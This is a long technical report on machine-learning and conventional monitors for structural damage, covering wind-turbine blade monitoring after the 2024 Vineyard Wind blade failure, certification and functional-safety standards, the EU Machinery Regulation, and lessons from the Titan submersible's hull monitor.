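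Running a simpler check alongside the network reduces reliance on it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, examines run-time assurance, in which a separate safeguard monitors a system while it operates. In the stiffener example, ordinary software could compare each signal with its baseline and raise an alarm whenever the correlation index exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of the network's output. Engineers could trace every line of that software to a requirement. The software would probably find only the larger disbonds, and because it would use the same eight transducers as the network, a fault in the glue could cause errors in both checks.

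## Testing and approving monitors for wind-turbine blades

An airline needs an authority's permission to replace a required inspection with a monitor, but a wind-farm owner usually has more freedom because blade inspection schedules come mainly from the manufacturer, the insurer and the project's permits. Owners can therefore adopt a learned monitor sooner, often with less evidence that it works. After the 2024 blade failure at Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, however, the US regulator made a working blade monitor a condition of operating the turbines.

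### How a blade differs from a wing

The Vineyard Wind blades are 107 metres long, more than three times the length of an A350's wing covers. Manufacturers mould a blade as two shells, then glue them together along the edges and to the shear webs inside. Each joint can run most of the blade's length, and a gap anywhere along it may matter.

A turbine blade also moves almost constantly. At seven turns a minute, for example, it would complete about 92 million turns in 25 years, and on each turn gravity bends it first one way and then the other. At that speed, a sensor near the tip of a 107-metre blade undergoes an acceleration about six times that of gravity. Strain readings rise and fall with every turn, so software has to compare readings taken at the same rotor position and similar wind speeds.

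Lightning is also a hazard. Blades contain metal conductors that carry a strike to the ground, and a monitor's copper wires can pick up part of the current. Optical fibres do not conduct electricity, so they avoid this problem, but the equipment that reads them still needs protection.

Where nobody is within reach of the blades, the decision to stop a turbine is largely financial. Stopping is worthwhile when:

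*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the damage is real, *L* is the extra loss if the turbine keeps running damaged, and *C* is the cost of stopping and inspecting it. Vineyard Wind's 62 turbines have a combined capacity of 806 megawatts, or 13 megawatts each, and offshore wind farms produce about half their capacity on average, according to The New Bedford Light's *Judge rules again for Vineyard Wind in its dispute with GE Vernova*. Stopping one turbine therefore loses about 156 megawatt-hours a day, worth about $11,000 at an illustrative price of $70 per megawatt-hour.

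The threshold for stopping a turbine should depend on the kind of damage suspected. Suppose a three-day stop and a $20,000 inspection cost $53,000 in total. If continuing to run the turbine could break the blade and cost $5 million, the owner should stop it when the probability of that loss is above about 1%. If continuing would only add $200,000 to a repair bill, the threshold is about 27%.

### The Vineyard Wind failure

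On 13 July 2024, a blade broke on a newly installed turbine that was still being tested. Albero Rojas (2026) reports in *A 351-foot turbine blade snapped off Nantucket during its first 6 hours* that the turbine had run for about six hours when a high-vibration alarm sounded and the turbine shut itself down. A helicopter crew found the broken blade an hour later. The blade broke about 20 metres from the root, according to Saving Seafood (2024), and most of it stayed attached at first.

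Debris fell into the sea and washed ashore on Nantucket and two smaller islands, according to a letter that month from the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM). The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore safety, reported no injuries. It ordered the wind farm to stop producing power and building turbines, and to preserve evidence. BSEE later required an analysis of the risk to personnel before anyone boarded a turbine.

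The official account of the cause still depends on the manufacturer. BOEM reports that GE Vernova, which made and installed the turbine, traced the failure to a manufacturing deviation, insufficient bonding in blades from its factory in Gaspé, Quebec, and found no design flaw. McGrady's *Two Years After Vineyard Wind Blade Failure, Government Investigation Still Not Completed* reports that BSEE's own investigation had produced no results after two years. BSEE has since become part of another agency, which has given no completion date.

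Inspection showed that the problem was widespread. GE Vernova re-examined more than 8,300 ultrasound images of installed blades and sent crawling robots inside the blades (Graziadei, *Feds Lift Suspension Order For Vineyard Wind Six Months After Blade Failure*). The developer's lawsuit claims that the manufacturer's analysis had found 68 of 72 installed blades defective, according to Utility Dive. The New Bedford Light reported that factory managers may have falsified quality-test data. If they did, a model trained on those records would have learned from defective blades labelled as sound.

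BSEE lifted the suspension on 17 January 2025, after BOEM approved a plan to remove the blades from up to 22 turbines. The new conditions banned further blades from Gaspé and required an independent agent to witness production of the replacements. They also required a drone or rope inspection within six months of installation. Graziadei quotes a further requirement that the companies show the blade monitor works and will stop the turbine if damage occurs. The quoted wording gives no damage size, probability of detection or time limit, so it does not define a test that a monitor could pass or fail. BOEM's approval letter requires the developer to report each year that it is complying with the new conditions.

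The manufacturer replaced nearly all the blades, and the defect delayed the project by two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Renewables Blocked From Wind Farm Exit Over Blade Dispute* (2026). The developer later sued to stop GE Vernova's turbine subsidiary from leaving the contract, and each side said the other owed it hundreds of millions of dollars. Pattanaik (2026), in *Vineyard Wind, GE Vernova end legal conflict over Massachusetts wind farm*, reports that they settled on confidential terms.

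*Vineyard Wind's Troubles Mount Despite Political Victory Lap* (2026), a post on the partisan blog Legal Insurrection, describes a court filing in which the wind farm's developer complained that sensors repeatedly tripped and stopped turbines. The post does not identify the sensors, so it is not evidence about the blade monitors, but it does show how unreliable automatic stops can harm an owner.

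### Which monitors could have detected the bonding defect

No official report has assessed this question. The judgements below are inferred from the reported cause and from how each method works.

| Method | Missing adhesive before start-up | Joint opening during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic scan (an inspection) | Good chance | Not practical on a moving blade |
| Guided waves | Possible close to the sensors | Possible close to the sensors |
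| Acoustic emission | No chance, because nothing is growing | Best chance, if the threshold is already set |
| Strain gauges or optical fibres | Poor chance | Possible close to the gap |
| Low natural frequencies | Poor chance | Probably only shortly before the break |
| Microphones outside the blade | Poor chance | Poor chance this close to the root |
| Infrared camera | Doubtful through a thick shell | Doubtful |

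The main obstacle is obtaining a usable baseline. The defect dated from manufacture, so signals recorded on the new turbine would have included it. There was also too little time to record enough of them. At one reading every five minutes, six hours would have supplied only 72 readings, whereas Tcherniak and Mølgaard trained their vibration monitor on 400, which takes about 33 hours.

Comparing the three blades on a rotor avoids the need for a long history, but it assumes that at least one of them is sound. If 68 of 72 blades were defective and the installers mixed them at random, the chance that all three blades on a turbine were defective was:

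68/72 × 67/71 × 66/70 = 84%

A monitor trained on the whole wind farm would have had the same problem. Its builder would have needed signals from blades that an independent scan had shown to be sound.

Guided waves also weaken as they travel, and Pillai and Sikdar note that this limits the method to small regions of a blade. If one pair of sensors covered half a metre of joint, a 100-metre joint would need 200 pairs. A blade with two glued edges and two webs, each glued to both shells, has six joints and could need up to 1,200 pairs. Monitoring only the most heavily loaded part would be more practical, but it would miss defects elsewhere.

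A poor bond can make the signal stronger. Pillai and Sikdar describe tests on the joint between the skin and spar of an unmanned aircraft's wing, in which more of the ultrasonic wave passed across defective bonds, probably because less of it leaked into the spar. An alarm triggered only by weaker signals would have missed those defects.

Acoustic emission monitoring had the best chance of giving a warning, because adhesive emits sound as it cracks. However, a new composite part also emits sound the first time it carries a higher load than before, and the software would have had to distinguish this from a failing joint. A vibration alarm did go off and stop the turbine, but it may have come only once the blade was breaking, and it did not save the blade. A correctly read ultrasonic scan at the factory was the better safeguard.

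### Detection tests on full-size blades

Few published tests involve full-size blades, and fewer still involve turbines in operation. The table lists the strongest of them.

| Study | Blade and conditions | Damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tcherniak and Mølgaard | Roughly 13 m, on an operating 225 kW turbine | Artificial opening of the trailing edge, 15–45 cm | At 32 turns a minute, every reading exceeded the threshold |
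| Krause and Ostermann | 34 m, in a fatigue test | Real | Microphones inside the blade detected it |
| Fremmelev and colleagues, *A full scale wind turbine blade monitoring campaign* | 52 m, in fatigue tests | Introduced in stages | Lower vibration modes were not sensitive to small damage |
| Taylor and colleagues, cited by Pillai and Sikdar | 9 m, in a fatigue test | Grew under repeated load | Guided waves were best for early, local damage |

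Tcherniak and Mølgaard's test is the most relevant to service because the turbine was running in real weather. However, the damage was large. An opening of 15 cm is a little over 1% of that blade's length, equivalent to about 1.2 metres on a 107-metre blade. The monitor also raised false alarms in almost 9% of later readings from the undamaged blade. All the damage was at one site on one blade, so the test counts as a single independent detection. It therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of detecting such damage is at least 5%.

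The fatigue tests provide better evidence about damage that grows naturally. One microphone inside a blade can cover far more of the structure than a guided-wave sensor, because sound from a crack spreads through the air in the hollow interior. But none of these studies tested enough separate blades for a detection curve, which would need at least 40 damage sites under the US military handbook's method. The two-stage classifier was tested on four 500 mm blades, which is also too few.

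Zhu and Sato's recordings cover many more turbines but include no confirmed damage. A wind-farm operator could fill that gap at modest cost by recording sound from every turbine before its regular blade inspections and comparing the recordings with the inspection results.

### Cracks heard from outside the blade

Two recent wind-tunnel studies examine how a crack changes the sound of a blade. In the study at Delft University of Technology, Zhang and colleagues made two defects by leaving out adhesive, which makes the work relevant to Vineyard Wind. One was a 125 mm gap in the glued trailing edge of a 1.2-metre blade, and the other was a gap of the same length between a shear web and the shell.

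The researchers first tested the blades without rotating them, in air moving at 30 metres per second. The healthy trailing edge was 4.0 mm thick and produced a tone at 1,260 Hz. The gap let the edge open to 5.5 mm, which added a tone at 920 Hz. When an insert widened the edge to 6.0 mm, the added tone fell to 860 Hz.

Detection was harder on the rotating blades. The edge at the gap had closed to 4.85 mm by then, which the researchers link to the tests taking place in different seasons. At 420 revolutions per minute, the cracked blade sounded almost the same as healthy blades below 1,300 Hz. It was louder between 1,700 and 3,000 Hz, but most of the extra sound came from near the tip, perhaps because the tip was slightly deformed. Clear tones appeared only after the researchers thickened the edge to 6.22–7.22 mm with tape.

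Rotor speed mattered as well. In a steady wind of 7 metres per second, the 6.22 mm edge gave these results:

| Turns per minute | Air speed at the damage | Angle between blade and airflow | Sign of the crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 13.7 m/s | 25° | None |
| 300 | 20.8 m/s | 13° | None |
| 420 | 28.3 m/s | 7° | Clear |
| 540 | 35.9 m/s | 4° | Clearer |

At steep angles, the air flows so differently over the two sides of the blade that the regular vortices causing the tone do not form. A monitor of this kind should therefore give no result in unsuitable conditions, rather than report that it found no damage.

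The method would probably have worked poorly at Vineyard Wind. A point 20 metres from the blade root moves at only about a fifth of the tip's speed. The sound from a trailing edge rises roughly with the fifth power of air speed, so a similar edge there would produce about 1/3,000 of the sound power of one at the tip.

The infrared camera revealed the missing adhesive at the shear web, but the signal was faint. In processed images of the rotating blade, the web was about 0.1°C cooler than its surroundings where it was bonded and about 0.06°C cooler at the gap. Lamps had heated the blade for 300 seconds, and the camera stood 1.75 metres from the plane of the rotor. The gap looked warmer than the bonded web on the stationary blade but cooler in the unprocessed images of the rotating one, so software that searched only for warm patches could miss it. The shell was only 2 mm thick. The time heat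 takes to pass through a material rises with the square of its thickness, so a 40 mm section would take about 400 times as long to show the same pattern.

*Aeroacoustic-based wind turbine blade trailing-edge crack severity identification* (Li, 2026, Eindhoven University of Technology) describes a neural network that estimates the width of a crack. The data came from earlier wind-tunnel tests on small, fixed blade sections with no crack or with openings of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 or 2.0 mm. For each microphone, the network receives an image showing how the sound's frequencies change over time. It also calculates five features of each microphone's signal, such as the average level and the prominence of its peaks, and uses them to set initial weights that favour the most informative microphones.

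The network's average accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 79.5% for a standard network and 81.6% for one with an ordinary method of weighting the microphones. Guessing would score 20% if the five classes were equally common. The network also worked well in turbulent air, which made the cracks easier to hear. The accuracy figure counts all errors equally, but mistaking a 1.0 mm crack for a healthy edge is more dangerous than mistaking it for a 2.0 mm crack, because it does not lead to an inspection. Li plans tests on a small rotating turbine.

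### What blade and monitor certificates prove

Several standards apply to a blade and its monitor, and a buyer can easily mistake compliance with one of them for proof that the monitor detects damage.

The international standard IEC 61400-5 covers the design, materials and manufacture of blades. DNV-ST-0376, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, has a similar scope. Full-scale structural tests follow IEC 61400-23. A laboratory pulls a sample blade to its extreme design loads, applies repeated loads to represent years of service, and then applies the extreme loads again. Passing shows that the design is strong enough when built correctly, but not that the factory bonded every later blade equally well. GE Vernova attributed the fault at Vineyard Wind to bonding at the factory.

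DNV certifies condition-monitoring systems under a separate document, DNV-SE-0439, which also covers the centres that interpret the data. Certification is evidence that the equipment and procedures suit their purpose, but it does not establish what size of damage the system can detect unless the assessment included tests on damaged blades. A buyer should ask for the results of any such tests, including the blade type and the number of independent damage sites.

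DNV has two recommended practices for the learned part of a monitor, neither of which is law. DNV-RP-0510 is a framework for assuring data-driven models, and DNV-RP-0671 covers complete systems that contain AI. Under DNV-RP-0671, a developer makes specific claims about the system and supports each with evidence. For a blade monitor, the main claim might be that it detects at least 90% of trailing-edge openings of 30 cm or longer on this blade type, within one hour, at wind speeds of 5–20 metres per second. The developer would need evidence about the sensors, the data, the trained model and the shutdown command.

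| Document | What compliance can show | What it does not show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61400-5 or DNV-ST-0376 | The blade design and manufacturing process meet the standard | That each blade is sound, or that a monitor would find a defect |
| DNV-SE-0439 | The monitoring system and its procedures suit the certified purpose | A probability of detection for a particular blade |
| DNV-RP-0510 or DNV-RP-0671 | The developer has a structured case for relying on the model | That the evidence covers the owner's blades and weather |
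| IEC 61508 or ISO 13849-1 | The shutdown function meets a stated level of reliability | That the model recognises damage |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The product meets the law's health and safety requirements | A detectable damage size |

### When an alarm can stop the turbine

An automatic stop may count as a safety function, meaning that people rely on it to reduce a risk. Functional-safety standards then apply to the whole chain, from the sensor to the equipment that turns the blades out of the wind. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. ISO 13849-1, which machinery builders often use, grades them by performance level, from a to e.

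For a function that rarely has to act, IEC 61508 uses the average probability that the function is out of order when needed. With a single channel and regular tests, this is roughly:

λ*T* / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and *T* is the time between tests. If the equipment fails silently once in 100 years on average and technicians test it every year, the probability is 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 0.5%. That falls within the SIL 2 range of 0.1–1%.

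This calculation covers random hardware failures only. If the neural network also misses 5% of dangerous blade damage when the hardware works, the chance that the turbine keeps running when it should stop is 1 − 0.995 × 0.95, or about 5.5%, which is 11 times the hardware figure. IEC 61508 deals with design errors mainly through requirements for the development process, but the developers of a neural network cannot specify its behaviour line by line. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses no more than 0.5% of damage, a builder would need to test it on 598 independent damaged blades without a miss. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI in safety functions, but it offers guidance rather than requirements that a certifier could check.

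A more practical arrangement keeps the turbine's fixed limits on vibration and rotor speed as the certified safety functions. The learned monitor can signal the ordinary controller to make an additional stop, but it cannot block or delay stops triggered by the fixed limits. If the monitor fails, the turbine still has the protection of those limits. But they might not stop the turbine until a blade is already breaking, so this arrangement should not be used to justify letting people near a blade with suspected damage.

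The type of stop also matters because sudden braking puts extra load on a blade that may already be weak. Having the controller turn the blades gradually out of the wind is probably safer unless the damage is getting worse quickly, but the turbine's designer should confirm this by calculating the loads on a damaged blade.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation originally gave 14 January, but a correction published in July 2023 changed the date. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text for later amendments.

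Under the regulation, most machinery makers may assess their own products, but an outside body, called a notified body, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. When a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine instead of selling it separately, the notified body must assess only that system.

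How the regulation treats a blade monitor therefore depends on whether people's safety relies on it and whether its behaviour counts as self-evolving. People's safety matters here because the definition of a safety component concerns danger to people, not the loss of a blade. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in service clearly qualifies, but one whose weights stay fixed after training is harder to classify. The table applies both criteria to five cases and is an interpretation, not official guidance.

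| Monitor | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Sends reports to a technician and cannot stop the turbine | Usually not a safety component |
| Stops the turbine to save the blade, while other functions protect people | Probably not a safety component |
| Stops the turbine to protect people, using a fixed vibration limit | Safety component, but outside the machine-learning category |
| Stops the turbine to protect people, using a network that keeps learning | Outside assessment required |
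| Stops the turbine to protect people, using a network fixed after training | Unclear, so the manufacturer should ask a notified body early |

The manufacturer can choose to have the notified body examine a sample of the design, approve and supervise the manufacturer's full quality system, or check each unit individually. None of these routes sets a minimum probability of detection for blade damage. The manufacturer must still define the damage that the monitor has to find, and must supply the test results.

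Owners who add a monitor to an existing turbine may also have duties under the regulation. If the new stop function counts as a substantial modification, whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected part. A change can count as substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk in a way that requires further protective measures. Before installation, the owner should therefore agree with the turbine's manufacturer on whether the monitor may stop the turbine and who is responsible if it fails to do so.

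## Acting on readings in service and the lessons of the Titan submersible

An alarm on a turbine or an aircraft protects people only if someone then inspects the structure or takes it out of use. Every monitor therefore needs an agreed response to its alarms, which the operator should write down before the monitor enters service, when no flight or contract depends on the decision.

The carbon-fibre submersible Titan had a monitor but no plan for acting on its readings. It imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its monitor compared readings with fixed thresholds rather than using machine learning, but an AI-based monitor could fail in many of the same ways.

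### From alarm to action

The procedure below is an inference from the two main investigations of Titan and from the tests in earlier sections, not an official standard.

| Event | Immediate action | Before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm while the structure is idle | Keep it out of use | Check the sensors, then scan the area with another method |
| Alarm during use | Reduce the load and move to a safe state, such as a landing or a gradual stop of the rotor | The same checks |
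| Loud bang, hard blow or sudden jump in the readings, but no alarm | Treat it as an alarm | The same checks |
| No reading, or a failed self-check | Record the reading as missing, not as sound | Repair the monitor or carry out the inspection it replaced |
| Alarm that the scan does not explain | Keep the structure out of use | Find the cause or inspect with a further method |

An alarm should reach two people at once. One must be able to take the structure out of service immediately, such as a turbine operator or the technician who reads a wing monitor. The other should be an engineer who is not responsible for the schedule. The alarm should make a sound and stay on until someone acknowledges it.

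The confirming scan should extend beyond the estimated position of the damage by at least the monitor's location error. A clean scan does not rule out damage. If an alarm has a 50% chance of being real and the scan finds 90% of damage, a clean scan still leaves a 9% chance that the structure is damaged. That risk may be acceptable for an unoccupied turbine, but not for an aircraft wing.

Whether the structure must stop at the first alarm depends on the monitor's role. If every inspection continues as before, the operator can allow limited use where tests have shown that the damage grows slowly. If the monitor has replaced an inspection or is the only safeguard, the structure should stay out of use until the check is complete. In either case, the procedure works only if:

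warning time > time to the next reading + time to decide + time to reach a safe state

The warning time is how long the structure survives after the monitor could first detect the damage. If technicians read a wing monitor every 50 flights, the wing must survive more than 50 flights with detectable damage. A turbine can usually stop within minutes, so a much shorter warning may be enough. The operator should plan around the shortest warning time in realistic tests, not the average.

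Anyone involved should be able to stop use of the structure. Resuming use should require a written decision from an engineer who has seen the inspection results, and nobody who would lose money from the delay should be able to overrule that engineer. This is difficult in a small company, where one person may own the business and run its operations. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible implosion and loss of life*, published in June 2026, describes a possible model from commercial shipping, where companies operating under an international safety code appoint someone responsible for safety who has direct access to top management and the resources to correct problems.

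When a monitor stops working, the inspection it replaced should resume by a fixed deadline, such as the date of the next planned reading. If no inspection can substitute for the monitor, the structure has to stay out of use until the monitor works again.

### Titan's hull and its monitor

*Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two full-size hulls. OceanGate, which built and operated Titan, scrapped the first after finding a crack in 2019. The second, completed in 2021, made every dive to the Titanic. Its main part was a carbon-fibre cylinder about 2.5 metres long and 13 cm thick, with a titanium dome at each end. The manufacturers cured the cylinder's five layers one at a time, with glue between them.

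Eight acoustic emission sensors inside Titan's hull picked up the sound of breaking fibres. The software counted each sound above a fixed amplitude as a "hit". According to OceanGate's last director of engineering, 30 hits in one dive triggered a yellow warning and 50 triggered a red one, which required the pilot to abort. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada could not establish the exact thresholds and found no guidance on what a pilot should do after a yellow warning. The warnings made no sound, and the support team on the surface did not receive the readings.

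The count returned to zero after every dive. If the hull had produced 29 hits on each of its 13 successful dives to the wreck, it would have accumulated 377 hits without triggering a warning. The software also ignored hits at the surface, and nobody used the monitor while the submersible was in storage or under tow.

OceanGate based the thresholds on the first full-size hull after it had cracked and on scale models built before the second. The NTSB points out that the company had made these differently from the second, five-layer hull, so they had different defects and their sounds were a poor guide to how that hull would behave before it failed.

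Three of the eight acoustic channels registered nothing in any of the 2022 dives for which data survive. Their sensors were probably faulty, because they registered nothing even on a dive when people on a nearby boat heard a bang from the hull. OceanGate could not tell during a dive whether a silent sensor was still working. If cracks had occurred evenly around the hull and each had registered on only one sensor, the five remaining channels would have counted 50 cracks only after about 80 had occurred.

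The monitor also had 16 strain gauges, arranged in pairs. One gauge in each pair measured strain along the hull and the other measured it around the hull. Five pairs were on the carbon-fibre cylinder, two on the forward dome and one on the titanium ring at the back. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, seven of the 16 gauges were not working properly by the time of the accident. Technicians could not reach the acoustic sensors or most of the strain gauges without dismantling the submersible.

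### The bang on dive 80

On 15 July 2022, Titan was returning from the wreck on dive 80 when people inside it and on a small boat at the surface heard a loud bang. At about the same time, the monitor recorded a burst of sound and a sudden jump in some strain readings. People on the support ship explained this as the hull shifting in its metal cradle.

OceanGate's chief executive looked at the data and wanted to continue. According to the NTSB, he told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Titan dived again four days later. It made three more deep dives that month, two of them to the wreck, and nobody inspected the hull thoroughly.

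OceanGate had responded differently in 2019. People on board the first hull had heard cracking on several dives before an employee saw a hairline crack. The director of engineering then refused to approve that summer's expedition to the Titanic. The company dismissed him soon afterwards, but it cancelled the expedition and later scrapped the hull. The decisive evidence was a visible crack, but on the second hull, an outer coating, fibreglass panels and an inner lining made visual inspection impractical. Staff told investigators that ultrasonic inspection was also impractical, partly because the thick wall weakened the signal.

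A US Coast Guard board similarly found that OceanGate should have analysed the 2022 data and acted on them, according to HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company never aborted a dive because of a monitoring alert.

The hull survived two dives to full depth after the bang, so the NTSB concluded that it must have suffered further damage before the fatal dive, dive 88. Titan spent much of the winter outdoors in St. John's, Newfoundland, where any water in the laminate could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 nautical miles across open sea. A study for the Canadian investigators found that towing alone was unlikely to damage a sound hull, but the study did not examine a hull that was already damaged.

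### Why a plot against time hid the change

In a sound hull, strain rises in proportion to water pressure, and therefore to depth:

strain = *k* × depth

Here *k* describes how easily the hull deforms. OceanGate plotted strain against time and depth against time in separate plots. The slope of the strain curve was *k* multiplied by the speed of descent. A 20% faster descent therefore looks the same as a hull that deforms 20% more easily, unless someone combines the two plots.

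The change was also easy to overlook because it appeared only in shallow water. At 33 metres a minute, a speed the surface team noted during the final descent, Titan would pass through the top 300 metres in about nine minutes. Dive 81 lasted 12.75 hours, so on a 15 cm wide chart of the whole dive, those nine minutes would take up less than 2 mm.

The NTSB's plots of strain against depth were straight lines for the 2022 dives through dive 80. On dives 81, 82 and 83, the readings from some gauges curved at shallow depths and then followed a straight line again.

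The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found a similar change at a gauge on the top of the hull, midway along the cylinder. The table shows how much steeper its strain curve was near the surface than over the whole dive:

| Depth | 5 August 2021 | 19 July 2022 (dive 81) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–300 m | 21% steeper | 98% steeper |
| 300–600 m | 8.5% steeper | 29% steeper |

The slopes on the two days were almost identical over the full descent. The differences in the table add up to only about 7% of the strain at the depth of the wreck, so they would be hard to see in a plot of the whole dive.

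Both investigations attribute the pattern to layers separating inside the hull. Separated layers deform independently at low pressure, but as the pressure rises, they press together and behave almost like a solid wall. If the damage had run through the thickness of the wall, the slope could have changed at every depth. The return to a straight line also suggests that the hull, not the gauges, had changed.

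The investigators disagree on how strongly this change is linked to the bang. The NTSB concluded that one or more delaminations probably formed at the end of dive 80. The Canadian board left the cause open because nobody inspected the hull, and the two dives it compared in detail were almost a year apart. The NTSB's dating seems stronger because it uses data from several dives in the same month, before and after the bang. The wreckage is also evidence that a delamination existed before the implosion. On a recovered piece of the innermost layer, the glue had rubbed flat and worn particles had collected in its gaps.

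### Evidence that monitoring could give a warning

OceanGate had some reason to trust its monitor. On 20 August 2020, monitoring data from a pressure-tank test of a one-third scale model made it clear that the model would fail. Staff stopped the test at a pressure equivalent to a depth of 2,500 metres, according to the NTSB. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada instead reports that both models from that summer failed, at 3,000 and 3,300 metres. Both accounts may be correct, because staff ran six tests on the two models and could have taken the same model deeper in another test.

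The Canadian investigators also found that strain readings in OceanGate's tests typically departed from a straight line before a failure. However, the time between that departure and the failure varied, and the company did not run enough tests to learn how much warning to expect. It had cured each 2020 model in one piece and never tested a five-layer hull to failure at full or reduced scale.

Strain gauges may give no useful warning of some failures. In a 2015 test, a carbon-fibre dome on an earlier model failed without warning from the gauges, apparently because it buckled. The NTSB concluded that Titan's hull probably also failed by local buckling, in which part of the wall suddenly bends out of shape.

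Even an early sign of failure might not have come soon enough. Engineers at a test tank can stop raising the pressure as soon as the readings look wrong, but Titan needed at least three and a half hours to surface from the depth of the Titanic and have a team outside unbolt the dome to let people out. The load would have fallen slowly during the ascent. OceanGate's estimate of 3 hours 13 minutes to surface from the last known position implies a speed of about 17 metres a minute. After an hour, the hull would still have been under about 70% of the pressure at which the ascent began.

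Nobody knows whether the monitor gave a warning on the last dive, because the implosion destroyed the data. In their final message, the crew said they had dropped two weights, which they would normally have done closer to the seabed. The message appeared on the surface team's screen about five seconds before the hull failed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thinks the crew were trying to slow the descent but could not establish why.

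### What machine learning could have changed

Neither investigation assessed whether machine learning would have helped, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Type of failure | What went wrong | Could a learned model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Three acoustic channels were silent and seven strain gauges were faulty | Partly, by flagging channels that stayed silent while others responded |
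| Sensing | The monitor was off during storage and towing | No |
| Analysis | Staff plotted strain against time | Yes, if the model received depth as well, but a simple plot was enough |
| Analysis | Thresholds came from other hulls, and counts restarted on every dive | Partly, by comparing each dive with earlier dives of the same hull |
| Decision | The company kept diving after the bang without a thorough inspection | No |
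| Design | Nobody could readily inspect the hull | No |
| Design | Nobody had measured the hull's fatigue life or the warning time | No |

A novelty detector is the most plausible improvement. OceanGate could have trained one on strain and depth from the hull's earlier dives, and it might well have flagged dive 81. But it would have had few dives to train on, and some of its data would have come from faulty gauges. Fitting a straight line to each gauge's readings and checking the top 500 metres for curvature would have needed less data, and an engineer could have checked the result by eye.

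A learned model might also have distinguished breaking fibres from other noise the acoustic sensors picked up, such as a tool dropped on deck. Predicting an imminent implosion is much harder. A classifier would need recordings from five-layer hulls that had failed, and there were none. Training it on the older hulls would have repeated OceanGate's mistake with its thresholds.

More accurate software, such as a learned alarm, would probably not have changed the decision to continue after dive 80, because people had heard the bang and the chief executive had looked at the acoustic and strain data before he made it. OceanGate's checklist counted even a late arrival as an anomaly and required staff to cancel a dive after three major problems, but the company had no set response to an abnormal strain reading. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate tended to sideline experts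 who objected to its plans, and by 2023 the company lacked people with engineering and marine expertise.

The design failures came before the monitor took any readings. When a contractor asked about modelling the hull's fatigue life, OceanGate replied that the acoustic monitor would detect damage in real time. It therefore relied on the monitor instead of knowing how many dives the hull could survive. According to the Canadian investigators, full-size hulls would normally go through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles, with nobody on board during any tests at sea. OceanGate pressure-tested the second hull in a tank four times before the hull began carrying people.

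OceanGate would have had to load several hulls of the same construction until they failed to find out how much warning the monitor could give. Those tests would also have measured the hull's strength and fatigue life, and might have shown that the hull was not safe to dive at all. When the Canadian investigators tested a trimmed-off end of the cylinder, the material's strength around the hull's circumference gave a safety factor of 1.11, below the 1.25 that OceanGate had set for the design.
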